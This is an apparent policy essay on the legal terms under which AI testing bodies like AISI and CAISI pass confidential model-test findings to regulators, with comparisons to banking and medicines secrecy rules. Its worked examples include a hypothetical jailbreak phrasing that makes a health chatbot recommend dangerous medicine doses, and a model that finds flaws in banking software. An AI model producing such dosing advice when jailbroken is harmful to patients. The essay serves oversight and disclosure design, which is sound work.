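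On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before release. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only classified information, but The Next Web had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or the description may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the point.

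CAISI's agreements with developers, which Protect Democracy did not ask for, may be easier to get. When the blogger Jericho (2024) asked NIST for a contract with a software security supplier, the agency sent all 84 pages in under four months, with some commercial details blacked out. A regulator should be able to get the disclosure terms by asking the testing body, without filing a public records request, and should ask before designing a channel around them.

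### What independent evaluators agree to

Private evaluators also work under contracts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest public guidance on these. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it with support from Google. The paper draws on input from 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of frontier developers. It recommends terms but does not survey signed contracts, and it does not cover testing by government regulators.

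The recommended terms mostly protect the developer. They would require the evaluator to respect the developer's intellectual property, destroy data, report security breaches, and avoid logging the model's answers in a way that would help someone train a copy. The evaluator's access would end on a fixed date. An evaluator that discovers a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours. No term expressly allows the evaluator to tell a regulator, though the recommended "responsible disclosure agreements" could include that permission.

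Hurel and colleagues also rate each kind of access against risks such as model theft, jailbreaks and accidental exposure. They rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous. Access to evaluation data and results is rated among the least dangerous overall, but its risk of accidental exposure is rated high. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. These ratings suggest that sending the MHRA a finding is much safer than giving it access to the model, provided the MHRA can keep the finding from leaking.

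Some developers also control what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text, because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that its other published reports had not required such approval. A regulator reading such a report cannot tell what the developer removed. A right to check the draft for errors and trade secrets would protect most of the same information without giving the developer a veto.

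### British law on confidentiality and public records

In English law, a duty of confidence can exist without a contract. It arises when someone receives non-public information in circumstances where a reasonable person would know it was secret. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tooling and details of their safeguards, which the duty would almost certainly cover. The testing agreement can widen or narrow the duty. Its most useful function for a regulator is to record the developer's consent, because AISI does not breach confidence by giving the FCA information that the developer has agreed it may share with the FCA.

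Without consent, AISI would have to argue that disclosure was in the public interest. English courts have been fairly receptive to this argument when the recipient is a regulator. In *Re a Company's Application* (1989), the High Court refused to stop a former employee of a financial firm from reporting it to its regulator. In *Woolgar v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (1999), the Court of Appeal let the police pass a confidential interview to the nursing regulator, but said that they should normally warn the person first, so that she could go to court. Both cases concerned suspected misconduct, whereas a weakness in a model often involves none. AISI's lawyers would have a respectable argument, but unless the agreement settles the matter, they would have to make it again for each finding, perhaps in front of a judge.

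The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers AISI because AISI is part of a government department, and no contract can change that. AISI can promise to consult the developer about a request for information, but it can't promise to refuse the request, because it can refuse only if an exemption applies. Several exemptions depend on who produced the information.

| Legal protection | What it covers | Does it cover the testing body's own results? |
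|---|---|---|
| UK, section 41 | Information from someone else, if release would be a breach of confidence that they could sue over | Usually only where they reveal what the developer supplied |
| UK, section 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm commercial interests | Yes, unless the public interest favours release |
| UK, section 22A | Continuing research that will lead to a published report, if early release would do harm | Yes, unless the public interest favours release |
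| UK, section 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes, unless the public interest favours release |
| US, exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the federal government | Usually only where they reveal what the developer supplied |
| US, exemption 1 | Properly classified information | Yes, if an official has classified them |
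| US, CRADA statute | Secrets of the research partner, and results of the joint research | Yes, for up to five years |

The Information Commissioner, who decides complaints about refusals, has accepted commercial arguments from the department that used to contain AISI. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner let the department withhold records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. The department relied on section 43 and on section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs. The public has a stronger safety interest in test results than in investment talks, so a developer cannot be sure that the Commissioner would decide a request for test results the same way.

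### American law, and whether the agreements are CRADAs

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 directs the government to protect the confidentiality and intellectual property of models under its review. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls this critical for developers who worry about public disclosure requests. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act also gives developers some protection. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. A testing agreement can include that promise.

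Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Act does not expressly exempt disclosure to another agency. A CAISI employee who wants to tell the OCC about a developer's safeguard will therefore want the developer's written consent, even if a court would probably allow the disclosure without it. The Act does not apply to the staff of METR or other private evaluators, who are bound by contract and ordinary trade secrets law.

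Results that CAISI produces may fall outside exemption 4, because they did not come from the developer. A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, can protect them. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner carry out specified research together, and the partner may contribute money, staff or equipment. The CRADA statute bars disclosure of the partner's own trade secrets. It also lets the laboratory protect jointly produced results for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner.

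It is unclear whether CAISI's testing agreements are CRADAs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. NIST has since renegotiated both, and its May 2026 announcement uses only the word "agreements". NIST required members of its AI safety consortium to sign CRADAs, so its use of another name in 2024 is some evidence that the testing agreements were something else. But the answer depends on whether NIST signed them under the CRADA statute. A regulator should ask whether it did, and so should a developer that assumes it has five years of protection.

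If the agreements are not CRADAs, a worried developer may press CAISI to classify the results. That would be worse for regulators, because few bank examiners or FDA reviewers hold security clearances. A CRADA can protect the results from public records requests and still let CAISI send them to named agencies.

### Choosing the terms

A clause that makes everything confidential would stop AISI telling the ICO even that a weakness exists, though it is simple to write and reassures the developer. It is better to set separate terms for the developer's own material (such as safeguard designs), the full test record, and the short statement of what the test found. The developer then has to accept that the short statement will be shared more widely than the rest, and both sides have to spend time agreeing on the boundaries between categories. AISI also keeps its own methods confidential so that nobody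 can manipulate the tests, as techUK (2024) noted, and a regulator that receives them will have to protect them too.

Nobody owns a bare fact such as a model's failure rate, so ownership of the results matters less than it may seem, but someone does own the copyright in the report. If the developer owns it, the testing body needs a licence to pass the report on. If they own it jointly, each may need the other's permission under British copyright law to copy the report, giving each a veto. If the testing body owns its reports and the developer may use them freely, the developer gives up little except control over them.

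The list of permitted recipients is the term most likely to exclude a regulator by accident. A British agreement that allows sharing "across government" probably covers the MHRA, which is part of the health department, but may not cover the Bank of England or the FCA, which is a company with statutory powers. An American agreement that permits disclosure to federal agencies leaves out California's privacy regulator. Naming every recipient gives the developer certainty, but the list goes out of date when governments reorganise. It suits both sides better to use a schedule that names regulators, includes their successors and can be extended by letter between the parties.

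The permitted purpose should at least cover the regulator's legal functions. If it were limited to "research" or "national security", as developers may prefer, the PRA could read a finding but not use it to change what it expects of banks. A broader purpose makes developers fear penalties, so they may ask in return for a ban on using findings for enforcement.

Notice and consent cause the hardest bargaining, because they determine whether the developer can stop a finding from leaving.

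| Option | What it costs the regulator | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | A higher risk of acting on a mistake | The chance to correct errors or prepare for questions |
| Notice after sending | Late corrections | Any influence over the text |
| Notice before sending, with a right to comment | A few days' delay | The power to stop the finding |
| Consent each time | Possibly the most important findings | Very little, except suspicion if it refuses |

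The best default is to require prior notice to the developer without giving it a veto. This follows the practice the court recommended in *Woolgar*, and it lets the developer correct technical mistakes before a regulator relies on them. Requiring the developer's consent would work well for minor findings but fail for serious ones, where the developer has the most reason to refuse.

An emergency exception lets the testing body skip the notice period. An exception for anything "urgent" could end up being used in every case, while one limited to immediate threats to life wouldn't cover a risk to a bank's payment system. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered the July 2026 incident, which shows how short the useful period for a warning can be. Hurel and colleagues recommend a deadline in hours for telling developers, which could also apply to telling regulators.

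Publication needs separate terms, and the right to send findings privately should not depend on the right to publish them, because permission to publish does not guarantee that anyone will. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. The site is a weak source, and it says CAISI published 40 evaluations when NIST says only that CAISI completed them, but its report is consistent with complaints from Congress later that summer. A regulator that depends on public reports can lose access to findings because of an order unrelated to the developer.

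A confidentiality period can easily be too long or too short. A model may be out of date within a year, so permanent secrecy about an old weakness gives the developer little and prevents regulators from learning from it. Trade secrets, however, can stay valuable for much longer. The data destruction terms that Hurel and colleagues recommend are also a problem for regulators, because an investigator may need the evidence two years after the test. The testing body could delete most of the model's outputs and keep the small part of the record that supports each finding.

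### A model clause

These choices lead to the following terms, in which "the Institute" is the testing body:

1. The Developer owns its model and everything it supplies. The Institute owns its methods, reports and findings. Both sides will keep the Developer's material and the full test record confidential.
2. A flaw in another company's product is not the Developer's confidential information. The Institute may report it to that company and to the national cybersecurity authority.
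3. The Institute may send a finding to any regulator named in the schedule, or to its successor, if the finding bears on a duty that the regulator enforces.
4. The Institute will send only what the regulator needs, which will usually be the version tested, the conditions, the result, its uncertainty and any repair. It will leave out working attack methods and the Developer's designs unless the regulator explains in writing why it needs them.
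5. The Institute will show the Developer the text five working days before sending it. The Developer may correct errors and point out trade secrets. The Institute will make the final decision.
6. If waiting could lead to serious harm to people, essential services or the financial system, the Institute may send the finding at once. It will tell the Developer within 24 hours.
7. The regulator must first agree in writing to use findings only for its legal functions, within any limits in the schedule. It must keep them confidential and tell the Institute about any public request for them. It may tell a firm what the firm needs to know to protect the public.
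8. The Institute may publish its findings after giving the Developer 20 working days to point out errors and trade secrets. The Developer may ask for up to 90 days' delay to repair a weakness, but may not forbid publication.
9. These duties last for three years, or for as long as a trade secret remains secret. The Institute will keep the evidence for each finding for three years, and may still send findings after the agreement ends.
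10. Nothing in this agreement prevents a disclosure that the law requires or protects.

The periods are starting points for negotiation. Researchers who report software flaws commonly use a limit of ninety days. The regulator's written promise in term 7 must be a separate document, because a contract between AISI and a developer cannot bind the FCA. In an American agreement, term 3 would also record the consent that a CAISI employee needs under the Trade Secrets Act.

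### A jailbreak that works on a health chatbot

Suppose AISI finds a phrasing that makes a widely used model recommend dangerous doses of medicine, and a company sells patients a medication assistant built on that model. The assistant counts as a medical device, so term 3 allows AISI to send the finding to the MHRA.

Under term 4, the MHRA would learn which version failed, how often, and whether the developer had repaired it, but would not receive the phrasing of the attack. The MHRA might well ask for the phrasing, and would have a good written reason to, because the assistant has its own filters and only a trial would show whether they stop the attack. AISI could more safely try the phrasing on the assistant, with the maker's agreement, and tell the MHRA the result.

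The five days' notice gives the developer time to start on a repair, but the MHRA should not have to wait until the repair is finished. CyberScoop reported that after government testers found one severe jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of trying to patch it. Such work can take much longer than five days. If patients were already using the assistant to decide their doses, AISI could use term 6 to tell the MHRA immediately. Term 7 would then let the MHRA warn the assistant's maker, which is neither a party to the agreement nor a named regulator. Without that permission, the MHRA could not explain the danger to the company best able to protect patients.

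If a journalist later asked the MHRA for the finding, the MHRA could not refuse on the ground that AISI would sue it, because the Freedom of Information Act rules out that argument between government departments. It could argue that the developer would sue, or rely on commercial harm or on section 38 of the Act, which protects people's health and safety. These are good grounds for withholding a phrasing that still exploits the weakness, but much weaker grounds for hiding that the weakness existed once everyone has repaired it.

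If the chatbot had no medical purpose, the finding might concern the CMA instead of the MHRA, and AISI could send it only if the schedule named the CMA. Listing several regulators at the start is therefore worthwhile, even if most never receive anything.

### A model that finds flaws in banking software

Suppose AISI gives an unreleased model payments software that several banks use, and the model finds three previously unknown flaws over a weekend. Information about the flaws needs different treatment from information about the model's ability to find them.

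The flaws are in someone else's product, so under term 2 AISI can report them to the software's maker without asking the developer. An agreement that treated every output of the model as the developer's secret would have prevented this. In the United States, CAISI might also report them to GOLD EAGLE. The administration launched this clearinghouse in July 2026 to speed up the discovery and repair of flaws in critical infrastructure, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026). CAISI could not assume that the OCC would hear of the flaws that way. Protect Democracy asked for the clearinghouse's terms of participation, but the government's list of the records it had found did not include any such terms.

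Information about the model's ability is commercially sensitive because a competitor could use it to judge how strong the next product is. But the PRA can prepare banks without knowing the product's name. It could act on the test conditions and a statement that a model likely to go on sale within weeks can find serious flaws in payments software. It should be careful about naming the flawed software to banks before its maker has a fix ready, since a warning to hundreds of firms may also reach criminals.

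The five days' notice may also end after the model is released, for example if AISI finishes the test on a Monday and the developer plans to release on Thursday. AISI could use the emergency term, but the developer might object that there is no serious risk because its filters will block attacks on banks. The parties can avoid this argument by cutting the notice to one working day whenever a release is due within two weeks.

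If CAISI runs the test in a classified environment, no wording in the agreement can let an OCC examiner without clearance read the result, because the developer's consent does not declassify it. The agreement can only commit CAISI to ask for an unclassified summary and to start writing it while the test is still running.

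## How banking supervisors share confidential information

Each regulator that receives findings under a testing agreement has to promise secrecy separately. Banking law avoids much of this work by attaching the duty of secrecy to the information. Banks tell their supervisors about bad loans, security breaches and cash shortages that could start a run if depositors heard of them. Supervisors pass some of this information to other authorities, and the law still protects it. An official designing a channel for AI findings could copy many of these rules, and could learn from a large bank failure in which sharing between supervisors worked badly.

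### The British ban and its gateways

Under section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator that first receives confidential information may not disclose it without consent, and neither may anyone who gets it from that regulator, directly or through others. The ban covers the FCA, the Bank of England (including the PRA), ministers, their staff and any outside experts they instruct. Consent must come from whoever supplied the information and, if it concerns someone else, from that person too. If a bank tells the PRA about a fault in a supplier's AI product, the PRA needs consent from both the bank and the supplier to tell anyone else, unless an exception applies.

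Information is confidential if it relates to anyone's business or other affairs and the regulator received it for its functions under the Act. This holds whether the regulator demanded the information or the bank volunteered it. The ban on disclosure does not cover facts already lawfully published, or summaries that reveal nothing about any particular person or firm. The PRA can therefore publish the average time that banks take to fix a software flaw without the banks' consent.

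Under section 352, a person who breaks the ban can go to prison for up to two years. Someone who receives information lawfully but uses it in a way the regulations forbid can go to prison for up to three months. The accused has a defence if they prove both that they had no reason to suspect the information was confidential and that they took all reasonable care.

The ban also protects information from public requests. Section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another statute forbids an authority to release, with no public interest test. Allen & Overy's *Financial Services Authority v Information Commissioner* describes a High Court ruling on how this exemption applies to information covered by section 348, after the FCA's predecessor refused a request. A testing agreement cannot give AISI the same protection because it is not a statute.

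Section 349 provides the disclosure gateways. It lets the Treasury make regulations that permit disclosure to help someone carry out a public function. The Treasury did so in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001, which contain these main gateways:

- The regulator may tell anyone, if this helps the regulator to carry out its own functions.
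- Anyone who holds the information may pass it to the regulator, a Secretary of State or the Treasury to help them carry out theirs.
- Anyone who holds it may disclose it for a criminal investigation or prosecution, in Britain or abroad, and for certain civil and insolvency cases.
- The regulator may tell a body on an official list, but only to help with the functions that the list gives for that body.

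The list is long, and some entries are much narrower than others. These come from its first schedule:

| Recipient | Functions it may receive information for |
|---|---|
| Takeover Panel | All its functions |
| CMA | Functions under the Act, and others that relate to supervising current or former financial firms |
| Pensions Regulator | Functions that relate to supervising the same firms |
| Information Commissioner | Functions that relate to claims management services |
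| Overseas financial regulators | Their regulatory functions |

The FCA could use this schedule to tell the Information Commissioner about a claims management company's nuisance calls, but not about a bank's data leak. To disclose the leak, it would need another gateway, most likely the one that allows disclosure for the FCA's own functions. A second schedule permits wider disclosure, but only of information not covered by certain secrecy rules that came from EU law. Better Regulation's *Disclosure of Confidential Information not Subject to retained EU law restrictions* shows that the CMA may receive this information for its functions under any statute.

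A recipient takes on the same duty of secrecy as the regulator and needs its own gateway before it can pass the information on. The regulator can also attach conditions, such as a ban on using the information in court, and the recipient must ask before departing from them. The Treasury's original version of the rule did not bind the financial regulator, ministers, the Treasury or the Bank of England when they received information.

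Banks get less secrecy than the opening ban on disclosure suggests. Allen & Overy's *Full disclosure* warns firms that section 348 does not protect them absolutely. A bank cannot veto a disclosure through the gateways, and the regulations do not require the regulator to warn the bank before making one.

### Confidential supervisory information in the United States

American bank regulators control confidential information more by owning it than by listing who may receive it. The eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) reproduces the Federal Reserve's rules, known as Part 261, and the other federal banking agencies have similar ones. Confidential supervisory information covers whatever the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in supervising, investigating or taking enforcement action against a financial institution. It includes examination reports, ratings, letters, and any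 part of another document that would reveal their contents. The definition excludes a bank's own business records while the bank holds them, but includes the Federal Reserve's copies.

All of this information remains the Federal Reserve's property, even when someone else holds it. A bank may show an examination report to its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors, and to suppliers who need it and have signed a suitable agreement. It may not publish the report, so it can't advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. An AI developer may well be free to publicise only its good test results, unless the testing agreement prevents it.

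The Federal Reserve can share confidential information with the OCC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and state bank supervisors for any legitimate supervisory or regulatory purpose, without waiting for a request. Most other public authorities, including the FTC, must write to the Federal Reserve's General Counsel. They must identify the information, state their legal purpose for wanting it, explain why they cannot get it from the bank or elsewhere, and promise not to pass it on without permission. The General Counsel may agree if the authority needs the information for its official duties and has given satisfactory assurances of confidentiality, and if sharing it would not disrupt the Federal Reserve's own work.

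Exemption 8 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies refuse public requests for material that is in, or related to, reports on the examination, operation or condition of financial institutions. The reports must be prepared or used by an agency that supervises such institutions. Courts have read the exemption broadly. Unlike exemption 4, it also protects the examiners' own conclusions. CAISI has no such exemption for its tests, so it matters a great deal whether its agreements are CRADAs.

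### Keeping legal privilege

Companies often ask their lawyers how serious a problem is before they report it. Legal privilege lets a company keep this advice out of court, but the company may lose, or "waive", the privilege if it shows the advice to an outsider. Most American appeals courts that have considered the question have held that a company cannot show advice to a government agency and still withhold it from private opponents. A bank that expects customers to sue might therefore hide its most useful documents from its supervisor.

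Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), which Congress enacted in 2006, a person who gives privileged information to a banking agency during supervision can still claim the privilege against everyone except that agency. A related provision, 12 U.S.C. 1821(t), lets certain financial agencies share privileged information with one another and with other federal agencies without waiving the privilege. Neither provision makes a document privileged if it was not privileged before.

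The protection depends on which agency receives the document. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the Bureau to either provision. Banks worried about what they could safely give it until Congress corrected the omission in 2012.

British law reaches a similar result by other means. The FCA and the PRA can't use their powers under the 2000 Act to demand privileged documents. If a bank chooses to provide one for a limited purpose, English courts will often let it keep the privilege against everyone else, but the bank should state the limits when it hands the document over.

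### Sharing between countries

A large bank may have a supervisor in every country where it operates. These supervisors often form a supervisory college, a standing group led by the supervisor from the bank's home country. Members compare their assessments, plan joint work and prepare for a crisis. Some colleges have a small core group for the most sensitive discussions and a larger one for general briefings, so that the supervisor of one minor branch does not receive everything. A college has no powers of its own, and each member works under the powers and secrecy laws of its own country.

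Memoranda of understanding between supervisors typically set out how to request information, what the recipient may use it for, when the recipient must ask before passing it on, and what the recipient should do if a court demands it. Most are statements of intent that neither side can enforce in court, so legal protection for the information has to come from national law.

National law may also require an agreement. The 2001 regulations allowed the British regulator to send information covered by EU secrecy rules to a regulator outside Europe only if a cooperation agreement provided for this. Before sending information to a foreign bank supervisor, the Federal Reserve must decide that doing so is appropriate for supervision and will not harm American interests. Where necessary, it also obtains the foreign supervisor's agreement to keep the information confidential as far as that country's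 law allows. That limit is a weakness, because the agreement gives less protection in a country whose courts or parliament can override it.

### From a bank to a consumer regulator

Suppose a bank discovers that its chatbot tells customers about refund rights that don't exist. The bank reports this to its supervisor and encloses a memo from its lawyers. The company that supplied the chatbot also sells it to shops, so the supervisor wants to tell the consumer regulator. In Britain the information would go from the FCA to the CMA, and in the United States from the Federal Reserve to the FTC.

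| Step | Legal test in Britain | Legal test in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The bank reports the fault | Does it relate to someone's business, and did the FCA receive it for its functions under the 2000 Act? (section 348) | Did the Federal Reserve obtain it while supervising the bank? (Part 261) |
| The bank encloses the lawyers' memo | Did the bank share it only for a limited purpose? (case law) | Did the bank submit it in the course of supervision? (section 1828(x)) |
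| The supervisor tells the consumer regulator | Do the bank and the supplier both consent, or does a gateway apply? (section 349 and the 2001 regulations) | Does the FTC need it for its official duties, and has it promised secrecy? (Part 261) |
| The memo goes too | Does the transfer stay within the bank's limited purpose? (case law) | Is the sender a covered agency and the recipient a federal agency? (section 1821(t)) |
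| The consumer regulator uses it | Does the use respect the FCA's conditions? (regulation 7) | Is the use one that the Federal Reserve authorised? (Part 261) |
| The consumer regulator tells a shop | Does the CMA have a gateway of its own? (2001 regulations) | Has the General Counsel given written permission? (Part 261) |
| A journalist asks for it | Does section 348 forbid release? (section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act) | Does it relate to a report on a bank's examination, operation or condition? (exemption 8) |

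In Britain, telling the CMA is the hardest step. The CMA wants the information to protect shoppers, not to supervise banks, so the first schedule does not allow the transfer. The FCA has to check whether the EU-derived secrecy rules apply to the information. If they don't, the second schedule allows the transfer and lets the CMA warn a shop where this helps the CMA do its job. If they do, the FCA could argue that telling the CMA helps the FCA protect bank customers, or it could ask for consent, which the supplier has an obvious reason to refuse.

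In the United States, the FTC normally has to ask the Federal Reserve for confidential information, and it won't ask about a fault it has never heard of. The Federal Reserve may also disclose information at its discretion, so it could approach the FTC first, but someone at the Federal Reserve would have to think of doing so. Sharing with the OCC is easier because the rules expressly allow it without a request.

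### The failure of Washington Mutual

Even a regulator with a clear legal right to information may struggle to get it from another regulator. Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank, became the largest bank failure in American history in September 2008, as the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* noted. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was its main supervisor, while the FDIC insured its deposits and would have had to pay if the bank's assets did not cover them.

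Federal law allowed the FDIC to examine any insured bank whenever the FDIC's board thought this necessary for insurance purposes, but a January 2002 agreement with the other banking agencies limited how it used this power. The FDIC had to ask a bank's main supervisor in writing and show that the bank posed "heightened risk". A bank met this test if it was short of capital or had an overall rating of 3, 4 or 5 on CAMELS, the supervisors' scale, on which 1 is best. Otherwise the FDIC had to convince the main supervisor that the bank's condition was deteriorating badly enough to cause trouble soon.

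*Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the inspectors general who audit the Treasury and the FDIC from within, called the logic of the agreement circular. The FDIC needed information to measure the risk, but had to prove that the risk was high before it could get the information. The OTS also set the CAMELS rating that usually decided whether the FDIC got access. The FDIC's own private rating, which ran from A (low concern) to E (serious concern), worsened long before the OTS changed its rating.

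| Year | OTS rating | FDIC private rating | Result of the FDIC's request for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2 | B/C | The OTS agreed, but excluded an affiliate that made subprime loans |
| 2006 | 2 | B/C | The OTS refused in September and allowed limited access in November |
| 2007 | 2 | B/C, then C | The OTS agreed, but withheld the files on home loans |
| 2008 | 2, then 3, then 4 | D, then E | The OTS agreed, but thought nine FDIC examiners a lot |

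When the OTS refused the FDIC's request in 2006, it wrote that it knew of no FDIC disagreement with its findings, so the FDIC had not shown a need to take part. The FDIC replied that the agreement did not require it to disagree first. Senior officials in Washington took about two months to settle the matter. Even then, the FDIC's resident examiner could work at the bank only while the OTS team was there, and had to send requests for information through the OTS.

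The home loan files that the OTS withheld in 2007 were the most important evidence, because careless lending was a major cause of the failure. The FDIC suspected that OTS examiners had not read enough of the files to understand the risk. The OTS considered reading them to be examination work, which was its own job, rather than part of assessing the insurance risk.

By May 2008 the FDIC thought the bank deserved a rating of 4 and needed another $5 billion in capital. The OTS kept its rating at 3 all summer and did not agree to a 4 until 18 September, seven days before it closed the bank. The FDIC could have taken enforcement action itself, but it would normally have had to make a formal recommendation and give the OTS 60 days to act. It would then have needed approval from its own board, which included the director of the OTS. FDIC officials decided that persuasion would be easier.

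The disagreement also affected Washington Mutual's insurance premiums, which depended on the OTS rating and not on the FDIC's private one. Between March 2007 and June 2008 the FDIC charged the bank $216 million, but the bank paid only $51 million because Congress had granted a credit to older contributors. A worse rating would have raised the charge and limited the credit sooner. The FDIC had estimated that the insurance fund could lose between $25.3 billion and $57.8 billion, but JPMorgan Chase bought the bank on the day it closed and the fund lost nothing.

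Better access might not have saved the bank. The FDIC had an examiner assigned to it full time from 2003 and noticed the growing risk, but still thought the OTS rating of 2 was right because borrowers were keeping up their payments. Even with its extra examinations, the FDIC did not challenge the rating until mid-2008. The inspectors general criticised both agencies. The case is strong evidence that the agreement obstructed the FDIC, but weaker evidence that the FDIC would otherwise have acted in time.

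### The revised agreement of 2010

The agencies rewrote their agreement in July 2010. *Approval of the Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations* (Thompson, Murton and Glassman, 2010) explained the changes to the FDIC's board. The most important change was that the FDIC had to give notice instead of getting permission. If it wanted to get information directly from a bank, it had to tell the main supervisor first and explain why the supervisor's own material was not enough. If the supervisor did not want the FDIC to join an examination, the FDIC could give reasonable notice and carry out its own.

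The new agreement also covered more banks, and the FDIC no longer had to argue about each bank's condition. A bank could qualify because of its size or complexity, or because of signs of risk in the FDIC's own insurance pricing. The FDIC could keep up to five full-time staff at the largest banks, whose parent companies had at least $750 billion in assets, and up to three at other large, complex ones. The 2002 agreement had allowed one examiner at each of the eight largest banks. The other agencies acknowledged in writing that the new agreement did not limit the FDIC's power under the statute.

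The main supervisors kept some protection against duplicated work. The FDIC still had to use their reports as far as possible, share its own results with them and meet them at least every quarter. John Dugan, who headed the OCC, supported the compromise but warned in *Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010) against undermining the main supervisor's responsibility for the bank. The FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, said that success would depend heavily on the agencies' ability to work together (FDIC, 2010). Congress abolished the OTS the following year.

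### What AI testing can borrow

British law already protects some AI findings. If AISI sends the PRA a finding about a developer's model to help it supervise banks, section 348 applies to the PRA's copy. The PRA then needs a gateway, or consent from both AISI and the developer, to pass it on. This is more reassuring for a developer than a regulator's written promise, because an official who leaks the finding commits a crime. Section 348 does not cover AISI's own copy, because AISI does not hold it for the FCA or the PRA.

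Section 353 of the 2000 Act also lets the Treasury make regulations that permit named persons to send information to the FCA or the PRA to help them with specified functions. Disclosing information under these regulations does not breach any duty. On this wording, the Treasury could name AISI without a new Act of Parliament, and AISI could then warn the PRA about a model even if its agreement with the developer forbade it. The regulations would not oblige AISI to share its findings.

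Information can also go from the PRA to AISI. If a bank reports a strange failure in an AI system, the PRA can ask AISI about it, because the PRA may share confidential information with anyone where this helps it do its own job. The gateway for disclosure to a Secretary of State would be less safe to rely on, because AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, whose ministers often hold titles other than Secretary of State.

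The United States has fewer existing rules that could protect these findings. A finding that the OCC uses to examine a particular bank could become confidential supervisory information. A general warning about a developer fits exemption 8 less well, because the developer is not a financial institution. The privilege rules do not cover CAISI, so a developer that gives CAISI its lawyers' advice about a known weakness may later have to show that advice to people who sue it. This gives the developer good reason to withhold the advice. Congress would have to add CAISI to the statute to fix this.

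If the PRA had to show that a model threatened banks before AISI would tell it anything, it would be in the same position as the FDIC was with Washington Mutual in 2006. The two bodies need a trigger for sharing that they can check without seeing the finding, such as several large banks using the model. AISI also should not decide alone whether the PRA needs more detail. The OTS treated requests for its files as criticism of its examiners, and AISI's specialists could easily react the same way to a bank supervisor's questions.

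The biggest difference is that a bank cannot refuse supervision. It needs a licence to operate, has to answer its supervisor's questions, and commits a crime if it knowingly misleads the FCA or the PRA. Parliament could therefore make the gateways wide without much risk that banks would stop supplying information. A developer that tests voluntarily can decline to hand over its next model if it sees that a finding might reach a prosecutor in another country. If AISI copied the gateways without a legal right of access, it would probably have to narrow them, at least for enforcement. Supervisory colleges for AI would have the same limitation. AI regulators from several countries could compare what they knew about a developer, but few could compel it to disclose more.

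The exception for anonymous summaries would also be less useful to CAISI. Britain has hundreds of banks, so a supervisor can describe a problem at one of them without identifying it, but CAISI has agreements with only five developers. If it announced that an unreleased model could break into payment networks, journalists would probably work out within a day which company had built it.

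## How medicines regulators share confidential information

Medicines regulators hold the exact methods companies use to make their products, a kind of secret that bank supervisors rarely see. A rival that learned a method could copy the product. But a company's file also contains facts about side effects and impurities that other authorities may need within days. Medicines law therefore protects manufacturing secrets more strictly than other confidential information and sets deadlines for reporting danger.

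### What the FDA may reveal

In the United States, section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids anyone to reveal trade secrets about methods or processes if the FDA acquired them through certain legal powers, including those over drug applications, device applications and factory inspections. FDA officials may share these secrets within their parent department, Health and Human Services, and with a court if they are relevant to a case under the Act. They can therefore share them with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which is also part of the department, but not with the FTC. A first offence carries up to a year in prison.

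FDA regulations define a trade secret narrowly, as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make a product and that took innovation or substantial effort to develop. Sales figures and unpublished trial results usually fall outside this definition. They may still be confidential commercial information, which the FDA withholds from the public but can share with other authorities.

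| Recipient | What it must put in writing | When it can get commercial information | When it can get trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another federal agency (21 CFR 20.85) | It will not pass the record on without the FDA's written permission | Without the company's consent | Only where the statute allows |
| A state authority (21 CFR 20.88) | It has legal authority to protect the information, and will not disclose it | With the company's consent, or if the FDA decides that sharing serves public health | Not under this rule |
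| A foreign authority (21 CFR 20.89) | The same as a state authority | The same as a state authority | With the company's written consent, or under a special agreement |

The rule for federal agencies is the simplest and requires only one written agreement (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). *Communications with foreign government officials* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015) gives foreign officials the same status as any member of the public unless an exception applies.

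State and foreign authorities must declare that they have the legal power to keep the information secret, because a local public records law could override a promise of secrecy. A foreign authority must also promise not to disclose the information until the company gives written permission or the FDA confirms in writing that it is no longer confidential, as the FDA explained when it amended the rule in 2000.

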